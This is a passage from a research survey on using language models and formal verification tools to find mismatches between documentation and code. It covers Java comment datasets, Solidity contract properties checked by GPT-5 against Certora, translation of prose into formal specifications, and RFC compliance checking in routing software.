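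The pairs labelled as mismatches also never appeared together in any version of the project, because the programmer replaced the old comment and the old code at the same time. This may explain why C4RLLaMA, which Rong and colleagues trained on this dataset, was much less precise on other code. Xu and colleagues checked a sample of its reports on the dataset and judged 83% of them correct. On their own set of 500 Java functions, with comments and code taken from the same version, it reported all 500 as mismatches, and only 8% of the sampled reports were correct. The precision of DocPrism, which had no special training, fell from 78% to 58%. Kiecker and colleagues suspect that the trained detectors learned patterns in the code that are unrelated to whether the comment is right.

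Bug collections have a different weakness. Many bugs affect unusual cases that the documentation doesn't cover, as Kiecker and colleagues point out. An earlier study used Defects4J, a set of recorded faults in Java projects with the code before and after each repair, and treated every faulty version as a violation of its documentation. Under that labeling, a checker that compares the code only with the comment would be marked wrong for accepting code that breaks no stated rule.

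For their own set, they looked for changes in which a developer had corrected only the comment. They read 4,474 changes in 28 projects and found 107 methods with a real error in the comment, 71 of them from versions that they could still compile and run. The labels are more trustworthy because a developer had acknowledged each error. But the set contains only errors that somebody noticed, and all of them are in the comments rather than the code. The corrected comments are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

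The labels for the 743 additional methods in this set are less certain. These methods come from the same classes as the corrected ones, and Kiecker and colleagues assumed that the methods' comments were right because the developer had not changed them. If mismatches were as common there as in the projects that Xu and colleagues sampled, dozens of these methods would have a mismatch. Some of CASCADE's apparent false alarms might then be correct, which would put its precision above 39%.

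Planting errors avoids most of this doubt and lets researchers compare faulty comments with faulty code directly. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) took 456 methods from 25 Java systems and made versions with an error in the comment, the code or both. They showed these to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and told the models not to assume that either the comment or the code was right.

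All seven models noticed errors in the comment much more often than errors in the code. They reported 67% to 94% of the faulty comments, but also 6% to 39% of the unaltered methods. Faulty comments raised each model's reporting rate by 55 to 77 percentage points over its rate for unaltered methods, while faulty code raised it by only 14 to 43 points.

A wrong statement in a comment may be easier to spot than a fault in the code, because the statement can be read directly, while finding the fault requires working out what the code does. Ulfat and colleagues graded the planted errors as heavy, normal or subtle, but a subtle error in a comment is not necessarily as hard to find as a subtle error in code. Some models missed many more of the subtle errors than the heavy ones. GPT-4o reported 76% of the heavy contradictions and 32% of the subtle ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped only from 96% to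 86%, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate.

These numbers also depend on the scoring rule, which counted a report only if it explicitly named a conflict between comment and code. A model got no credit for detecting the problem if it described it only as a fault in the comment. Under a looser rule that accepted any sign of a conflict, Opus 4.6's detection rate on planted contradictions rose from 78.1% to 98.5%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 15.1% to 78.9%. Some of those false alarms may be real mismatches, because the researchers inspected the planted errors by hand but describe no similar check of the original methods.

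A correct comment above faulty code is usually the more dangerous case for security, and these models did worst on it. A test set containing only faulty comments could therefore overstate how well a model would find faulty code.

### Whether to correct the comment or the code

The user who reported the startsWithAny mismatch suggested either correcting the comment or making the method ignore case. The developers changed one word in the comment. Changing the code would have altered the results of any program that relied on the existing behaviour.

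The error probably came from copying. Apache Commons Lang's *endsWithAny is case sensitive* records the same false statement in the comment for a neighbouring method. That comment also described text that "starts with" one of the items, though the method checks endings. Another user later wanted the behaviour described in the comment and asked on Apache's tracker for a version of startsWithAny that ignores capitals, having already written one for their own use.

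In other cases the code was at fault. CASCADE found one such case in Bogus, a C# library that generates test data. According to the comment, a method returns a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum that the caller chooses. But a rounding error crashed the method when the minimum was close to the largest number the type can hold. The comment described what users would want, so it was the code that needed fixing.

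A third find, in the Rust finance library RustQuant, fits neither description. A function stores a new price and returns the difference between the new price and the old one, but its comment mentioned only the storing. CASCADE's tests checked that the function returned the new price, so they failed. The code was correct and the comment contained no false statement, but Kiecker and colleagues reported the omission, and the comment was improved as a result. Xu and colleagues would classify this as an under-promise, which DocPrism is designed to filter out. The filter removes many useless reports, but it probably removes a few useful ones too.

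Models are poor at deciding whether to trust the comment or the code. Ulfat and colleagues also asked the models they tested to rank the comment, the code and two other pieces of information by reliability. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed a meaningful tendency to rank a faulty comment lower, and no model reliably did so for faulty code. Six of the seven models stated about as much confidence when they missed a contradiction as when they found one. Xu and colleagues designed DocPrism to highlight the conflicting passages and leave the repair to the developer.

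None of these studies reports the share of mismatches that developers resolved by changing the code. Kiecker and colleagues found errors in both code and comments in real projects, but do not say how many of the ten fixes were to each. The older comment checkers still provide better evidence, though their results differ. The first fixes after @tComment's reports were mostly to comments, while iComment found slightly more bugs than bad comments.

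## Solidity contracts checked one stated property at a time

Comments omit so much detail that a checker's score depends partly on how someone interpreted them. In *LLMs as Verification Oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) avoided most of this problem by giving a model one precisely worded property at a time and asking whether a Solidity contract always satisfied it. Solidity is the most common language for smart contracts.

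The researchers began with five contracts: a bank, a vault, a bet on a price, a payment splitter (which divides incoming money among several people) and a lending protocol. They altered each by hand to create variants, many with subtle errors, and worked out which properties held in which variants. Each pairing of a property with a variant is one task. Their dataset has 2,034 tasks, while the largest earlier one had 323. They ran the models on 667 tasks: every task for the two most complex contracts and a sample for the other three. The property held in 326 of these tasks and failed in 341.

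### A bank whose customers can be programs

The bank has 17 versions and 27 properties. In outline, the original version works like this:

```
function deposit():
    credits[sender] = credits[sender] + amount received

function withdraw(amount):
    require 0 < amount <= credits[sender]
    credits[sender] = credits[sender] - amount
    send amount to sender
    require that the sending succeeded
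```

One property is that a successful withdrawal leaves every other user's balance unchanged. The code violates this property, even though withdraw changes only the sender's entry. The sender can be a contract, and sending it ether, Ethereum's currency, runs a function in that contract. That function can get a second contract to deposit money in the bank, which raises the second contract's balance before the withdrawal finishes, though nobody loses any money.

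*Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026), a follow-up study, reproduces the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5, which was that the property is false. In its counterexample, contract A has 10 ether in the bank and withdraws all of it. While the withdrawal is still running, A gets contract B to deposit 1 ether, and B's balance rises from 0 to 1.

A small change to the code can reverse the correct answer. Solidity's `transfer` instruction also sends ether, but it gives the recipient very little gas, the budget for computation. If a bank paid its users with `transfer`, the recipient would have too little gas to trigger a deposit, so the property would hold.

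The prompt required a verdict of true, false or unknown, an explanation and, if the property was false, a counterexample. To avoid ambiguity in the properties, it also instructed the model to ignore transaction fees and to assume that a "user" is never the contract itself and that too little ether exists for anyone's balance to overflow.

### How often GPT-5 and GPT-4 were right

GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 92% of the tasks. GPT-4, an older model that does not reason before it answers, was correct on 63%, excluding 11 tasks where it answered "unknown". Bartoletti and colleagues count a property that holds as a "positive", so their "false positives" are missed mismatches. GPT-5 missed 32 of the 341 mismatches (9.4%) and raised false alarms on 24 of the 326 properties that held (7.4%). GPT-4 missed 39% and raised false alarms on 34%.

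| Contract | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-5 accuracy | Mismatches GPT-5 missed | GPT-5 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 71% | 95% | 3 of 68 | 3 of 53 |
| Vault | 66% | 92% | 3 of 56 | 5 of 50 |
| Price bet | 61% | 91% | 8 of 92 | 6 of 66 |
| Payment splitter | 55% | 86% | 15 of 85 | 7 of 75 |
| Lending protocol | 66% | 95% | 3 of 40 | 3 of 82 |

GPT-5's false-alarm rate is far below the rates Jin and Chen measured on short Python functions. The properties were worded precisely, which probably helped, as it may have with Bayer and colleagues' C programs. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 judged the same properties and raised false alarms on a third of those that held.

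Almost half of GPT-5's missed mismatches were in the payment splitter, often because it missed an integer overflow. It also sometimes failed to account for a contract receiving ether without any of its functions running, which happens when another contract self-destructs and sends it the remaining balance. Many of its false alarms involved `transfer`, because it failed to account for how little the recipient can do with the gas provided. It handled all of these features correctly most of the time, so the errors don't come from a simple gap in its knowledge of Solidity.

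The high score on the lending protocol, the most complex of the five contracts, is weak evidence that models can handle complexity. Bartoletti and colleagues changed this contract more cautiously because they worried about getting the correct answers wrong, so several properties had the same answer in most variants. More of the properties concerned a single operation, and many assumed standard tokens, which ruled out surprises like the one in the bank contract.

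The researchers also read 304 of GPT-5's explanations. Among the 273 that accompanied a correct verdict, they found logical errors in only two, although 26 left out a necessary step or assumption. Of the 31 that accompanied a wrong verdict, 15 contained no logical error. These had other faults, such as skipping a step or misreading the property, so a reader who checked only whether the argument was valid would have accepted them.

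### Two formal verification tools on the same properties

Bartoletti and colleagues compared GPT-5 with two established tools. The Certora Prover checks a contract against properties that the user writes in a special language. SolCMC, which has come with the Solidity compiler since 2019 (Alt, Blicha and colleagues, *SolCMC*, 2022), checks statements that the user inserts into the contract. Both tools turn the contract and the property into logical formulas and pass them to a program that searches for a solution.

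Neither tool's language can express every property, so the researchers could write only 494 of the 667 tasks for Certora and 254 for SolCMC. The table's percentages for each tool exclude tasks on which that tool returned no answer.

| Checker | Tasks | No answer | Accuracy | Missed mismatches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | 494 | 5 | 77% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5 on Certora's tasks | 494 | 0 | 91% | 10% | 7% |
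| SolCMC | 254 | 48 | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-5 on SolCMC's tasks | 254 | 0 | 90% | 14% | 5% |

GPT-5 was also correct on 92% of the 173 tasks that Certora's language could not express. Some of these tasks involve properties about what users can do over several transactions, such as always being able to withdraw their money from a contract. Developers care a good deal about such properties, which are easy to state in English.

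Tools based on mathematical proof can also make such errors. Solidity's full behaviour is too complicated for them to handle, so they prove properties of a simplified version of the contract. If the simplification leaves out something that can happen, the tool may prove a property that the contract violates. Certora did this with the bank contract, wrongly reporting that withdrawals never affect other users' balances. SolCMC gave no answer with one of its two solvers and correctly answered "false" with the other, but supplied no counterexample.

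A simplification can also cause false alarms by allowing things that never happen. Certora looks for violations starting from any contract state that the user has not excluded. For a bank contract, it might start from a state where credits add up to more than all the money ever deposited. The user has to find and write down the invariants that rule out such states.

For some properties, Bartoletti and colleagues had to supply these invariants and other assumptions themselves. The tools' scores therefore depend partly on how well the researchers used them, and Certora's own engineers might have got better results from the Prover.

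### Counterexamples that a computer can run

A verdict alone is of limited use to a developer, who still has to decide whether to believe it. If a property holds, a proof that a computer can check would settle the matter. Neither GPT-5 nor the two tools provide one, so users have to trust them when they report that a property is true.

The most useful evidence that a property fails is a list of transactions leading from the contract's deployment to the violation, because anyone can run them and see the violation. Certora supplies only the state in which the violation occurs, without showing that the contract can ever reach it. SolCMC tries to supply the transactions but seldom succeeded in these experiments. GPT-5 described them in prose, with some details missing.

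In *Neuroforger*, Bartoletti and Lipparini had GPT-5 write counterexamples as working code. A person first writes the property as a test, leaving gaps for the users, amounts, earlier transactions and any extra contracts. For the bank, the test records a user's balance, has someone else withdraw money, and checks that the first user's balance has changed. GPT-5 then fills in the gaps or judges that the property holds.

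A testing program then runs the completed test. If the test fails, GPT-5 receives the error and tries again. A person also checks that the model has filled each gap with the right kind of content, since it could otherwise insert an extra transaction where a number belongs.

The researchers tried this only on the bank, using 22 of its 27 properties. GPT-5 produced working counterexamples for 48 of 52 violated properties, eight of which needed at least one correction. There could be no false alarms on the 57 properties that held, because the tool reports a violation only after the test has run successfully. For 11 of those 57, GPT-5 first proposed a counterexample that failed when run, then dropped it.

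The researchers excluded one more task from the score. The ground truth listed its property as false because a violation was possible in theory, but causing one would have taken 2²⁵⁶ − 1 function calls, more than any computer could ever make, so the property is true in practice.

When the tool finds no counterexample, it outputs "true?" because the search may have failed. It also can't handle a property such as "users can always get their money out". A counterexample would have to show that no series of transactions releases the money, which a single test can't do. The guarantee covers only the test, so if its writer misunderstood the English property, a counterexample that runs perfectly may be irrelevant to what the developers promised.

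### Two published audits

The five contracts in the dataset are small, so Bartoletti and colleagues also tried GPT-5 on the two most recent formal verification reports that Certora had published. One was about Safe, a digital wallet in the form of a smart contract. That audit covered more than 40 contracts and ended in January 2025 (Certora, *Safe v1.5.0*, 2025). The other was about infiniFi, which pays a return on deposits of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady price. The security platform Cantina, which ran a contest to find bugs in infiniFi's code, listed the code at 2,417 lines.

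Each report lists properties in English, and Certora had also written a formal version of each one for its tool. GPT-5 received only the English versions. Its training data ended in September 2024, before the reports existed, so it could not have memorised their results.

Certora had found that all 25 Safe properties held, but GPT-5 called 13 of them false and one unknown. In seven of these 14 cases, the English and formal versions of the property had different meanings. Four of the formal versions covered only calls that succeed, but the English did not mention this condition. In another case, the English described a call as changing a stored setting, but the formal version required only that the setting end up with the value in the call, which could be the value it already had. The report also listed this weaker property separately, in accurate English, with the same formal version.

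The researchers found five more such differences in the infiniFi report. One property used "greater than" in English but "greater than or equal to" in the formal version. In all 12 cases, GPT-5's verdict was correct for the property as written in English, although in one case it first reached that verdict through an arithmetic mistake. Once the researchers added the missing conditions to the English, GPT-5's verdicts matched Certora's.

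These differences matter because few readers of an audit report can check the formal version. They rely on the English, which in these cases overstated what Certora had proved. GPT-5's objections would have been useful to someone editing the report, but less useful to a developer looking for faults in the wallet, since correcting the wording resolved each one.

In another six cases, GPT-5 and Certora examined different versions of Safe. Certora ran its tool on a version with delegate calls disabled, while GPT-5 read the original contract. A delegate call lets a contract run another contract's code as if it were its own, so that code can change the wallet's stored data. GPT-5 found that delegate calls could violate these six properties, and the researchers confirmed this.

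Bartoletti and colleagues say that Certora's report did not mention this change and that they discovered it only by inspecting the tool's run. But when Certora's engineers submitted their verification files to the Safe project, they included a note that mentions "minor munging as explained in the audit report", as reproduced on the test-tracking site Coveralls (2025). "Munging" here means altering code so that the tool can handle it. Both accounts could be accurate if the report mentioned alterations without saying that they disabled delegate calls.

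The last disagreement about Safe concerned hashes, the short codes that blockchains compute from data to identify it. Certora's tool automatically assumes that two different pieces of data never produce the same hash, and the property holds only if that is true. A shared hash is extremely unlikely but possible, so "unknown" was a defensible answer.

### Violations that GPT-5 missed in infiniFi

GPT-5 did less well on real violations in infiniFi. The study describes seven properties that Certora had reported as violated. GPT-5 classified four of them as holding, but the researchers confirmed that three of those four were violated. It classified the other three as violated, but only one of its counterexamples was sound, and the other two relied on faulty arithmetic. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to write the numbers out in full, it dropped those two counterexamples and incorrectly reported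 that the properties held.

Without help, GPT-5 found a valid counterexample for only one of six confirmed violations. The sample is very small, but the rate is much lower than the 91% of violations it detected in the dataset.

Several of these failures involved very large or closely matched numbers. The researchers counted four arithmetic errors, all with numbers in scientific notation. In one, GPT-5 divided 6 × 10¹⁸ by 3 × 10¹⁸ and got 2 × 10¹⁸ instead of 2. One of the three missed violations came from the way the contract rounds numbers. The other two involved hooks, which are functions that run automatically in response to other events. GPT-5 found both after the researchers added "Pay attention to hooks" to the prompt, but they knew to add it only because Certora had already found the violations.

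GPT-5 was much better at explaining violations that Certora had already found. When researchers gave it the states that Certora had reported, it supplied transactions leading from deployment to all but one of them. These transactions made up for the main weakness in Certora's counterexamples.

GPT-5 classified the remaining state as impossible, while the researchers checked it by hand and could not decide. In that state, one user's reward weight was 1.5 × 10¹⁸, but the total for all users was only 1.33 × 10¹⁸. Certora's formal property was supposed to exclude a total smaller than one user's share, but it compared the two numbers after scaling and rounding had made both equal to 4. The researchers suspect it should have compared the original numbers.

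Bartoletti and colleagues closely examined only the properties that GPT-5 or Certora had called violated, because the systems were too large for anyone to work out the correct answer for every property. If both wrongly accepted a property, the error would have gone unnoticed. The list of properties may also be incomplete. *Safe Smart Account Audit Summary*, by the security firm Ackee, describes a medium-severity flaw that earlier audits and formal verification had missed. An outsider could use the contract that creates new wallets to create one for a user while skipping a further step the user had requested. Ackee found the flaw by running the code on many generated inputs. Existing wallets were not affected, and the Safe code no longer contains the function involved.

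### From exact properties to ordinary documentation

The 92% accuracy was measured on properties worded with unusual care. The property in the bank example applies only to successful withdrawals and only to users other than the sender. Even Certora's specialists left conditions like these out of several English properties they wrote for publication. Comments and white papers leave out far more, so GPT-5's accuracy on them would probably be lower.

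As with the Python functions, precision would fall on finished code, where violations are rarer. If a project's code violated 50 of 1,000 stated properties, GPT-5's error rates from the dataset would give about 45 real reports and 70 false alarms, a precision of 39%. Requiring a runnable counterexample for each report would remove most of the false alarms. If the results for infiniFi are typical, finding the violations would still be harder than removing false alarms.

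Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with a model released in 2026. *Neuroforger* came out in May 2026 but used GPT-5. Models have become much better at mathematics since GPT-5, so newer models would probably avoid most of the arithmetic errors. The disagreements over wording are likely to persist, because GPT-5 was usually right about those, and a better model given the same English would have to give the same answers.

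Writing the properties can itself expose faults. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes this happening in work on the Monad blockchain. An ordinary review by Anthropic's Claude had missed several bugs that became apparent once the engineers had written precise specifications and worked out what they needed to prove. Category Labs also warns that a proof about a model of a system can miss faults in the real code if the two differ. Similarly, not all of Certora's results for the altered version of Safe applied to the original.

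## Formal statements checked against the prose they came from

In *Neuroforger*, a person rewrote each English property as a test before GPT-5 looked for a violation. A model can also do this translation, turning the prose into a formal specification or an executable check. A conventional tool then proves or tests the code against the result. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* describes a commercial programming tool that turns written requirements into properties and tests the code against them.

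A proof covers every possible input, and anyone can run it again after the code changes. But the proof tool never sees the prose, so it can't notice anything that the translation left out. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the danger with a program that should sort a list:

```
Requirement:       sort the list
Formal statement:  the output is in increasing order
Program:           ignore the input and return an empty list
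```

If a program is required to sort a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the statement, and a tool can prove that it does. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A model that compared the program directly with the original requirement would almost certainly object, so a careless translation can be worse than not translating the requirement at all.

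### Errors of translation

A formal statement about a function usually has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs the function must handle, and the *postcondition* describes what must be true when it finishes. Either part can be too strict or too loose, which makes four possible errors. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four with a function that looks for a number in a sorted list. The function should return the number's first position, counting from 0, or -1 if the number is absent.

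| Error | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Each number must be larger than the one before | Ignores faults that appear only in lists with repeats, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Precondition too loose | The list may be unsorted | Can reject correct code over inputs that it never had to handle |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer may not be -1 | Rejects correct code when the number is absent |
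| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the number will do | Accepts code that returns position 3 when the first 20 is at position 1 |

Agarwal and colleagues had models translate 581 programming-contest problems into formal statements for Verus, a proof tool for the language Rust. They then ran the statements on the contests' official tests and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 77.8% of the problems correctly, and the other leading models translated 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. A model that judged the translations by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests exposed.

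Translating ambiguous prose into a formal statement requires choosing one reading. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a HumanEval exercise about removing duplicates from a list. The description doesn't make clear whether to remove every copy of a repeated item or keep one. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading, and only one matched what the exercise's author meant. Someone who sees only that the proof succeeded won't know which reading the postcondition uses.

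If the translator also reads the code, it can copy the code's fault into the formal statement. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two other models contest problems with 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, without revealing which were right. Some wrong programs passed the proof because the model had written a statement that was too weak to exclude the fault or that described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompts at best reduced the problem. Hiding the code isn't a simple remedy, because the proof tool also needs details from it, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop.

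Wang and colleagues also compared this method with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes the program's state in plain English at each stage and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program was correct. The scoring may explain part of its lead, because a correct program counted as rejected whenever the tool failed to complete a proof.

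### Generated checks on historical Java bugs

In *Breaking the Myth*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on about 1,500 examples to write postconditions for Java methods. The model works from a method's comment, its name and inputs, and an outline of related classes. It isn't given the method's code, so it can't copy a fault from it. The system then adds code that raises an error if the postcondition is false when the method finishes, and runs the project's tests.

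The evaluation used 726 of the repaired Java bugs in Defects4J. The trained model wrote ten postconditions for each method, and a bug counted as detected if at least one postcondition passed all the tests on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. The model detected 80 bugs (11.0%). GPT-4o, which is much larger, detected 86, and the best model in the comparison detected 92.

These rates are low even though the evaluation was favourable. Every bug in Defects4J comes with a test that triggers it, so the postcondition only had to reject the wrong result. But as Kiecker and colleagues pointed out, many of these bugs concern behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention, so a faithful translation of the comment could not catch them.

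False alarms were common. On average, 72.3% of the postconditions compiled and 43.0% also passed all the tests on the repaired code, so about 40% of those that compiled rejected code that the tests treat as correct. The researchers could use the repaired code to discard these postconditions. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version, so a failed check could mean that either the code or the postcondition is wrong.

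One wrong check was for a method that adds an option to a command-line program. The method's comment reads "ensure that all parent options are also added", but the generated postcondition required the number of options to grow by exactly one. Correct code that also adds a parent option would fail this check. The model produced more than 4,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of reasoning before writing the condition. Across the whole test, accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell.

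A single check can also both accept wrong code and reject correct code. For the method described earlier that inserts text into a web page, an older system required only that the result contain the original text. This check would accept code that doesn't replace "<" with a harmless equivalent, and it would reject correct code whenever the text contained "<", because the replacement changes the text.

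CASCADE reduces such false alarms by also running each test on a newly written version of the method, but this removed most of the real mismatches it had found. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) instead builds the formal specification in small steps to improve the translation. It detected more Defects4J bugs than the systems Lee and Heo compared it with.

### Translating the formal statement back into English

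The claimcheck tool checks the translation itself, without running any code. It uses two models:

1. The first model reads the formal statement and describes in plain English what it guarantees. It doesn't see the requirement.
2. The second model compares this description with the requirement, decides whether they express the same guarantee, and names any difference. It doesn't see the formal statement.

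In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array. The formal statement had the right structure but the wrong range of positions. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second model flagged this as removing an element from the wrong end.

Amster and colleagues argue against the simpler method of showing one model both texts and asking whether they agree. They say the requirement biases the answer, since a model given "sort a list" is likely to interpret the formal statement as describing sorting. In an experiment of theirs that supports this, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when the first model could see the requirement.

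The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Only 362 of the pairs concern software, and these involve short textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Each of the other 2,872 consists of a mathematics competition problem and a theorem statement in one of the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

The researchers made the faulty pairs by changing the requirement or the formal statement. In all 182 faulty Dafny pairs, the code still passes the proof tool. A checker could do well just by detecting edits, so the researchers also rewrote 1,029 correct statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a double negation, and kept them labelled as correct.

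Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every row of the table below, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote claimcheck's descriptions. Each score is the average of the share of faithful statements the checker accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected. The "list" names harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. Claimcheck's judge also receives it, so the second row is the fairer comparison.

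| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct question with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

On Dafny, claimcheck rejected about 15 of the 180 faithful statements and accepted about 10 of the 182 faulty pairs. The direct question with the list rejected about 26 of the faithful statements and accepted about 14 of the faulty pairs.

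On Lean, Claimcheck wrongly rejected about 13% of the faithful statements, down from about 29% for the direct question with the list. But it accepted nearly 12% of the faulty ones, up from about 4%. Someone about to rely on a proof might prefer the direct question here, because a wrongly rejected statement leads to some extra reading, while a wrongly accepted one makes the proof misleading.

A stronger judge may also make the second step unnecessary. When Amster and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash the direct question, it scored between 91.4 and 94.8. It beat claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the three mathematical languages. The back-translation changed Gemini's score by less than a point compared with the direct question and the list, though it raised weaker models' scores by as much as 27 points over the plain question. In these runs, the judge also saw the formal statement. That version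 had been the weaker one with Claude, so the full method might still help a strong judge.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones models make when they translate. Among the faulty statements, 92% in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq simply negate the original. *Mathesis*, an earlier study cited by Amster and colleagues, used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand. The direct question did better there, scoring 0.85 against 0.65 on a measure that combines precision and recall. That study used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, but the errors in its statements were more realistic.

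### Comparing the two texts clause by clause

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses back-translation to choose among several candidate translations. Its tool, Monty, works on single English statements about Java methods. One such statement is that after a method inserts an item into a list at a valid position, the item will be at that position. The position just past the last item is also valid, since inserting there extends the list, but one candidate translation left it out.

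Monty works as follows:

1. A model writes five candidate translations.
2. The tool discards candidates that don't compile and runs the method on generated inputs to see which of the others hold.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English. It then checks whether every clause of the original appears in the new text and whether the new text adds anything. The tool averages eight such scores and discards candidates below a threshold.
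4. The tool keeps the best candidate that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. If both exist, it looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user what should happen.

To find mismatches, a tool must keep candidate formal statements that the code violates. Many earlier tools keep only those that the code satisfies, which assumes that the code is right and discards the statements that would expose a fault.

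Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 statements about 22 Java classes and evaluated several ways of scoring the candidates. Each figure below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct candidate above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Scoring method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct question, with information about the method | 0.622 |
| Translate back and compare the two texts as wholes | 0.610 |
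| Translate back and check whether each text implies the other | 0.608 |
| Translate back and compare clauses in both directions | 0.618 |
| The same, with information about the method | 0.659 |

Back-translation alone did not improve on the direct question. Comparing clause by clause added little, and most of the gain came from telling the model more about the method, which the direct question also did. The researchers did not try a direct question that asks the model to compare clause by clause, so back-translation may contribute nothing to the final score. On the 20 tasks where they had planted faults in the code, the full method scored 0.510, about the same as guessing.

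Monty as a whole was more useful than these scores suggest, mainly because it can decline to answer. On the main set of 416 statements, the first attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, was right 312 times (75.0%). Monty's choice was right 315 times, but it gave no answer on about 70 tasks, so 91.6% of the answers it gave were right. Stronger models left less room for improvement. On a subset of 96 statements, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 87 times on the first attempt and 88 times with Monty.

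The models did much worse on 66 English statements that the researchers had deliberately made wrong or misleading. Monty translated 38 of them faithfully with GPT-oss, a larger open model, but only 5 with Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards formal statements that look true of the code. This bias is especially harmful in a search for mismatches, because a translator that silently corrects the prose removes the contradiction the check should reveal.

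For most tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the English from the correct formal statement, so the wording was probably more exact than in ordinary comments. With GPT-oss, Monty was right on 33 of 39 statements that one of the researchers wrote by hand.

### Agreement with the author's intention

Human experts also make translation errors. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny collection to be wrong, and that the paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. The same problem occurs in professional audits, where 12 of Certora's published properties differed in meaning between their English and formal versions.

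With so many flawed statements, an imperfect filter is still worthwhile. If 280 of 1,000 formal statements were flawed, a filter with claimcheck's error rates on Dafny would correctly reject about 265 and wrongly reject about 60. About 15 of the 675 accepted statements would still be flawed, which would reduce the share of flawed statements from 28% to roughly 2%. The real figure would probably be higher than 2%, since these error rates come from planted errors in textbook programs.

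Zeng and colleagues propose a test that uses a proof tool instead of a model as judge. The tool checks whether the formal statement allows any result other than the one the code produces. In their example, a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its formal statement only requires a result of at least a. Many wrong answers meet that requirement, so the test rejects the statement. It would reject the sorting statement for the same reason. A statement that exactly describes faulty code would still pass, so Zeng and colleagues add a translation back into English for the user to confirm.

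Sometimes the prose has the same error as the formal statement. Amster and colleagues took their Dafny programs from a benchmark that also contains 60 programs in which someone had weakened both the description and the formal statement. The two often still agree, although both fall short of what the program should do. The researchers left these cases out because they couldn't label them reliably by rule.

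Monty's question to the user is about a concrete case, so it can cover points the prose leaves out. For the list method, the question is whether inserting a missing value should count as a correct insertion, which the English statement doesn't specify. Only nine of the 416 main tasks produced a pair of candidates suitable for such a question. The researchers also simulated the user by taking the answers from the correct formal statement, so it is unknown how well real programmers would answer.

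## Software checked against internet and token standards

Standards are easier to translate into checks than most prose because they are unusually exact. Internet standards are published as numbered RFCs ("Requests for Comments") with numbered sections, so a checker can cite the passage that the code violates. The capitalised words that Bradner defined, from MUST down to MAY, indicate how binding each requirement is.

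A standard also tends to have many implementations, so a model can extract the requirements once and a tool can reuse them on thousands of programs. Programmers can compare implementations without a model, but a difference doesn't show which program is wrong, and the comparison misses mistakes that the programs share.

### An agent that reads routing software

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*, looked for violations that don't make a program crash, which ordinary security testing rarely notices. Their tool, RFCAudit (also called RFCScan), works as follows:

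1. An indexing agent writes a short description of every function in the code, then combines these into descriptions of whole files and directories.
2. A detection agent takes one section of the RFC at a time and uses the descriptions to find the functions that should implement it.
3. It judges whether those functions do what the section requires. If it can't tell, it fetches more code, such as the functions that they call.
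4. When it finds a violation, it reviews its own reasoning and either confirms the report or drops it.

Zheng and colleagues tested RFCAudit on six protocols from two open-source projects, FRRouting (a set of routing programs) and lwIP (networking software for small devices). Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tool made 83 bug reports, and the researchers judged 68 of them correct, a precision of 81.9%. Those 68 reports covered 47 distinct bugs, because a standard may state the same requirement in several places. Checking one protocol cost about $5 and took 81 minutes on average.

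By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 20 of the 47 bugs or approved fixes for them. Seven of those 20 were already in the projects' records, so developers had accepted 13 of the 40 new bugs. All 20 were in FRRouting, and developers had not yet responded to the 11 bugs in lwIP. No developer had rejected a report.

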